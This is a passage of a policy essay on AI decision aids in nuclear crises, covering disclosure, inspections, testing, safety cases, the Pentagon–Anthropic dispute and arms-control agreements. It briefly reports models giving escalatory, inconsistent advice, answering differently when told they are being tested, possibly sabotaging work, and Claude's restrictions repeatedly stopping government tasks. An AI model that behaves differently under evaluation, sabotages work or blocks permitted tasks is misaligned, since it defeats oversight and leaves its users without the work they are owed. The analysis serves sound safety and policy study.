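Armed forces have long faced a similar choice with secret weapons and sensors. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that a state is more likely to reveal a secret capability to a rival if it could replace it with another, and if the rival may struggle to counter it. Their earlier short essay, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), gives examples from the Cold War.

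In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines, but it kept this secret because it feared the Soviets would make them quieter. A spy ring told the Soviets anyway, and the United States needed years to recover even part of the ability. In 1983 the United States published its intercepts of Soviet air defence after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner. This disclosure risked less because the interception method, though useful, was hardly unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

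A state can also show what a capability does without revealing how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked while apparently feeding them false details about the technology. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth aircraft. Holmes thinks governments should reveal the capability and keep the technical data secret.

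The theory needs one change to fit decision aids. A countermeasure to a weapon always hurts the weapon's owner, but when A learns about B's aid, A may respond the way B wants, such as by letting the food ships through. B should therefore publish the lines it wants A to respect and keep quiet about what it would tolerate, although A can still ask the public model about both.

### A published rule against nuclear first use

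Suppose B has nuclear weapons and announces that its aid will never recommend using them first. Many models could follow such a rule, so B reveals nothing it couldn't replace. Whether B gains depends on why A has been holding back. If A fears a nuclear attack, it can relax its own forces, which makes both sides safer. If A has the stronger navy and only B's nuclear threat restrains it, A can immediately put more pressure on B without penalty. A state in Pakistan's position, which relies on the threat of early nuclear use, could lose a lot by announcing the rule. China, which already has a policy of no first use, would lose little.

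The rule can help even if A doubts that it is real. In the earlier pre-emption example, a state should strike first if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 60 per cent. Suppose A puts that chance at 70 per cent if B's aid is free to recommend a nuclear strike and 40 per cent if it isn't. A should then wait if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that the rule is real.

But an attacker would want to announce such a rule too, so B would have to allow inspections to convince a sceptical A. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why that so often fails. An agreement has to give the watching side a good enough chance of catching a cheat without revealing so much that the other side becomes easy to attack, and sometimes no amount of inspection can do both.

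They think this happened in Iraq after the Gulf War. Saddam Hussein's government had no weapons programme to hide, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow him. Other governments were never reassured, and the United States invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France wouldn't accept arms limits without inspections. The most successful agreement of that period covered large warships, which each side's spies could count without inspectors.

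A simplified version of their model shows the difficulty. An agreement on the rule is worth 10 a year to B, but each day of inspections also lets A learn other things about the aid, which harms B. B could gain 3 by secretly removing the rule. Each day of inspections adds 10 percentage points to the chance that A finds out. If A does find out, B loses the next year of the agreement. B will keep the rule only if its expected loss from cheating is at least 3.

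| Days of inspection a year | Expected loss from cheating, if each day costs B 0.5 | Expected loss from cheating, if each day costs B 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 4.8 | 1.6 |

Four days of inspections are enough to deter cheating if each day lowers B's payoff by 0.5. If each day lowers it by 1, no number of days is enough, because the inspections use up the agreement's value before they make cheating too risky.

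A decision aid probably belongs in the right-hand column. Nobody can check its instructions from outside, the way a spy could count battleships. An inspector who reads them to find the nuclear rule will also see B's objectives and anything else B tells the aid. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, which makes it harder to limit only the military ones. If B uses the same model for logistics and diplomatic cables, the inspector may learn about those too.

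B could reduce the exposure by letting inspectors test the aid on agreed nuclear scenarios, using a sealed machine that shows only whether the aid recommended first use. B could also publish a hash of the model and its instructions, which is a short code computed from the files that changes if the files are altered. Inspectors could later use it to check that the files were the same without reading them. Neither step would prove that B's officers consult the inspected aid in a crisis rather than a different one.

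### Testing before use

B needs to test its aid whether or not it shares the results with A. A useful test repeats each scenario many times and varies the wording, the countries and the order of the facts. Jensen and colleagues found that the most escalatory models were also among the least consistent, so a single reassuring answer is most likely to misrepresent those models.

The testers should also vary what they tell the model about the test. Chupilkin recommends treating a statement of the test's purpose as part of the experiment, since it can change the answers. Chupilkin also warns that developers can alter commercial models without notice. B can avoid this by keeping a fixed copy of the model on its own network, but it then has to repeat the tests whenever it installs a new version or rewrites the instructions.

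Some military tests are already public. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) is a benchmark built from the law of war, the rules of engagement and American military ethics regulations. It measures whether models answer correctly and whether they refuse, and the results revealed critical gaps. Even if B's aid passed, B would not learn whether A could exploit it, because an aid can give lawful advice that A finds easy to predict.

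Matlin and Riedl demand an auditable safety case, which goes further than any score. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Safety-critical industries have used them for decades, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reconsiders how they should work for the most advanced AI. For B's aid, the main claim might be that it won't draw B into a war that B doesn't want. Narrower claims under it would be that the aid almost never recommends a first strike and that officers catch its bad advice in drills. B should also claim that an adversary who has studied the public model can't find a safe way to exploit the aid. This claim is easy to leave out because testers usually examine what a system does, not what an opponent could do with that knowledge.

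A safety case takes a lot of time and labor. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes how Anthropic examined the risk that its Claude Opus 4 model might sabotage people's work. Anthropic needed six months and information from hundreds of people to produce a 60-page report covering nine routes to catastrophe. A case about crisis advice would need different evidence, and B might have to revise it each time the model changed.

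A safety case can also give false comfort. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that careless work on the aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, had missed the danger. An outside auditor is meant to catch such failures.

Publishing the evidence would help more people find errors in it, but it would also help A. From the nuclear benchmark's published rates, A can already see which models are erratic and which countries draw the most aggressive advice. Results for B's own aid would be far more valuable to A, because it would have measurements instead of guesses about the private instructions. Published scenarios can also end up in training data, and a new model may then recognise the test. B could instead show everything to cleared auditors and publish only the method and their verdict.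 That would protect the aid, but A would have to trust auditors whom B chose.

### The maker's influence over the model

A government that buys its decision aid from a company also depends on choices the company made. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the company's restrictions on Claude turned this dependence into a legal question. On March 3, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

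One of the laws defines that risk as the chance that any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. On September 25, two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and trains it to follow a written constitution of values. The restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once, and a dispute over an operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government also feared the company might "pull the plug at any time", while officials were looking for a way to use its Mythos model.

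The judges disagreed about whether motive mattered. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis from a technology trade association, the majority read "manipulate" as skilful control of any kind, so Anthropic's conduct mattered regardless of its motive. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deceptive acts by hostile people. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law doesn't cover "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

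In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, had ruled that the parallel designation under the other law was unconstitutional retaliation. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

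The case concerns a supplier's control over a model, not an adversary's ability to predict it, but it affects both secrecy and reassurance. A company that publishes its model's values gives every customer's adversary a guide to the model's behaviour. If B makes its supplier remove those values from the fielded version, A can predict B's aid less accurately and has less reason to think it is restrained. A supplier that built in a rule against recommending nuclear first use, and refused to remove it, would be imposing the kind of restriction that the majority treated as a risk. A rule that B's government wrote would avoid that problem, but A might find it less convincing because the government could delete it without asking anyone.

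### What agreements cover

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, and not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That rules out a machine that launches by itself, but it doesn't cover advice, so an AI aid that recommended a nuclear strike to a president would comply. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which 60 countries have endorsed, begins to set shared norms for responsible behaviour. It doesn't address what an adversary can learn by questioning a model.

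Horowitz classes the declaration as a confidence-building measure, which is less formal than arms control and helps rivals avoid a war neither intends. He also proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Under the original, the two sides notified each other and shared information to reduce misunderstandings about naval movements, and he thinks this slightly lowered the risk of accidental conflict. The new agreement would encourage states to share information about the AI-enabled systems they deploy, so that rivals are less likely to mistake a malfunction for an attack. Of the three remedies, this one comes closest to addressing the problem of prediction, because it is meant to make behaviour less surprising. But it covers drones and ships, not the advice officials receive, and Horowitz expects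 it to work best in peacetime.

He recognises the difficulty that Coe and Vaynman describe. Even an informal agreement might require disclosures that expose a state's capabilities or help a rival improve its own systems. States may find it easiest to agree on measures that make AI safer without making it more powerful, comparable to the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, though he says it remains unclear how this would work technically. Writing in spring 2026, he also mentions continuing unofficial talks between Americans and Chinese on AI safety, and a separate dialogue between the two countries on maritime incidents that an agreement could build on.

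CSET suggests that states commit to restraint in operations against each other's AI systems when those operations could cause escalation. Such a commitment might cover stealing B's decision aid or planting false data in it. It would not easily extend to A's analysts, who have only paid a company for answers, and nobody could enforce a ban on questioning a model that A has downloaded.

A and B could instead run the same crisis scenarios through the same open-weight model and discuss the results together, without revealing the aids they have fielded. Each would learn which of its movements the model misclassifies as an attack, and could warn the other before making them.
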